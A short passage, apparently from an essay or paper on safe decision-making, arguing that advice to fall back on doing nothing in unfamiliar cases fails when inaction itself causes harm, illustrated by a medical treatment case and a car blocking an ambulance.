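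That advice holds only if doing nothing is harmless. In the treatment example, doing nothing loses up to 20 per patient, and a car stopped in front of an ambulance could cause a death. When a case has no close precedent, no competent mentor and no harmless default, none of these theorems offers any protection.
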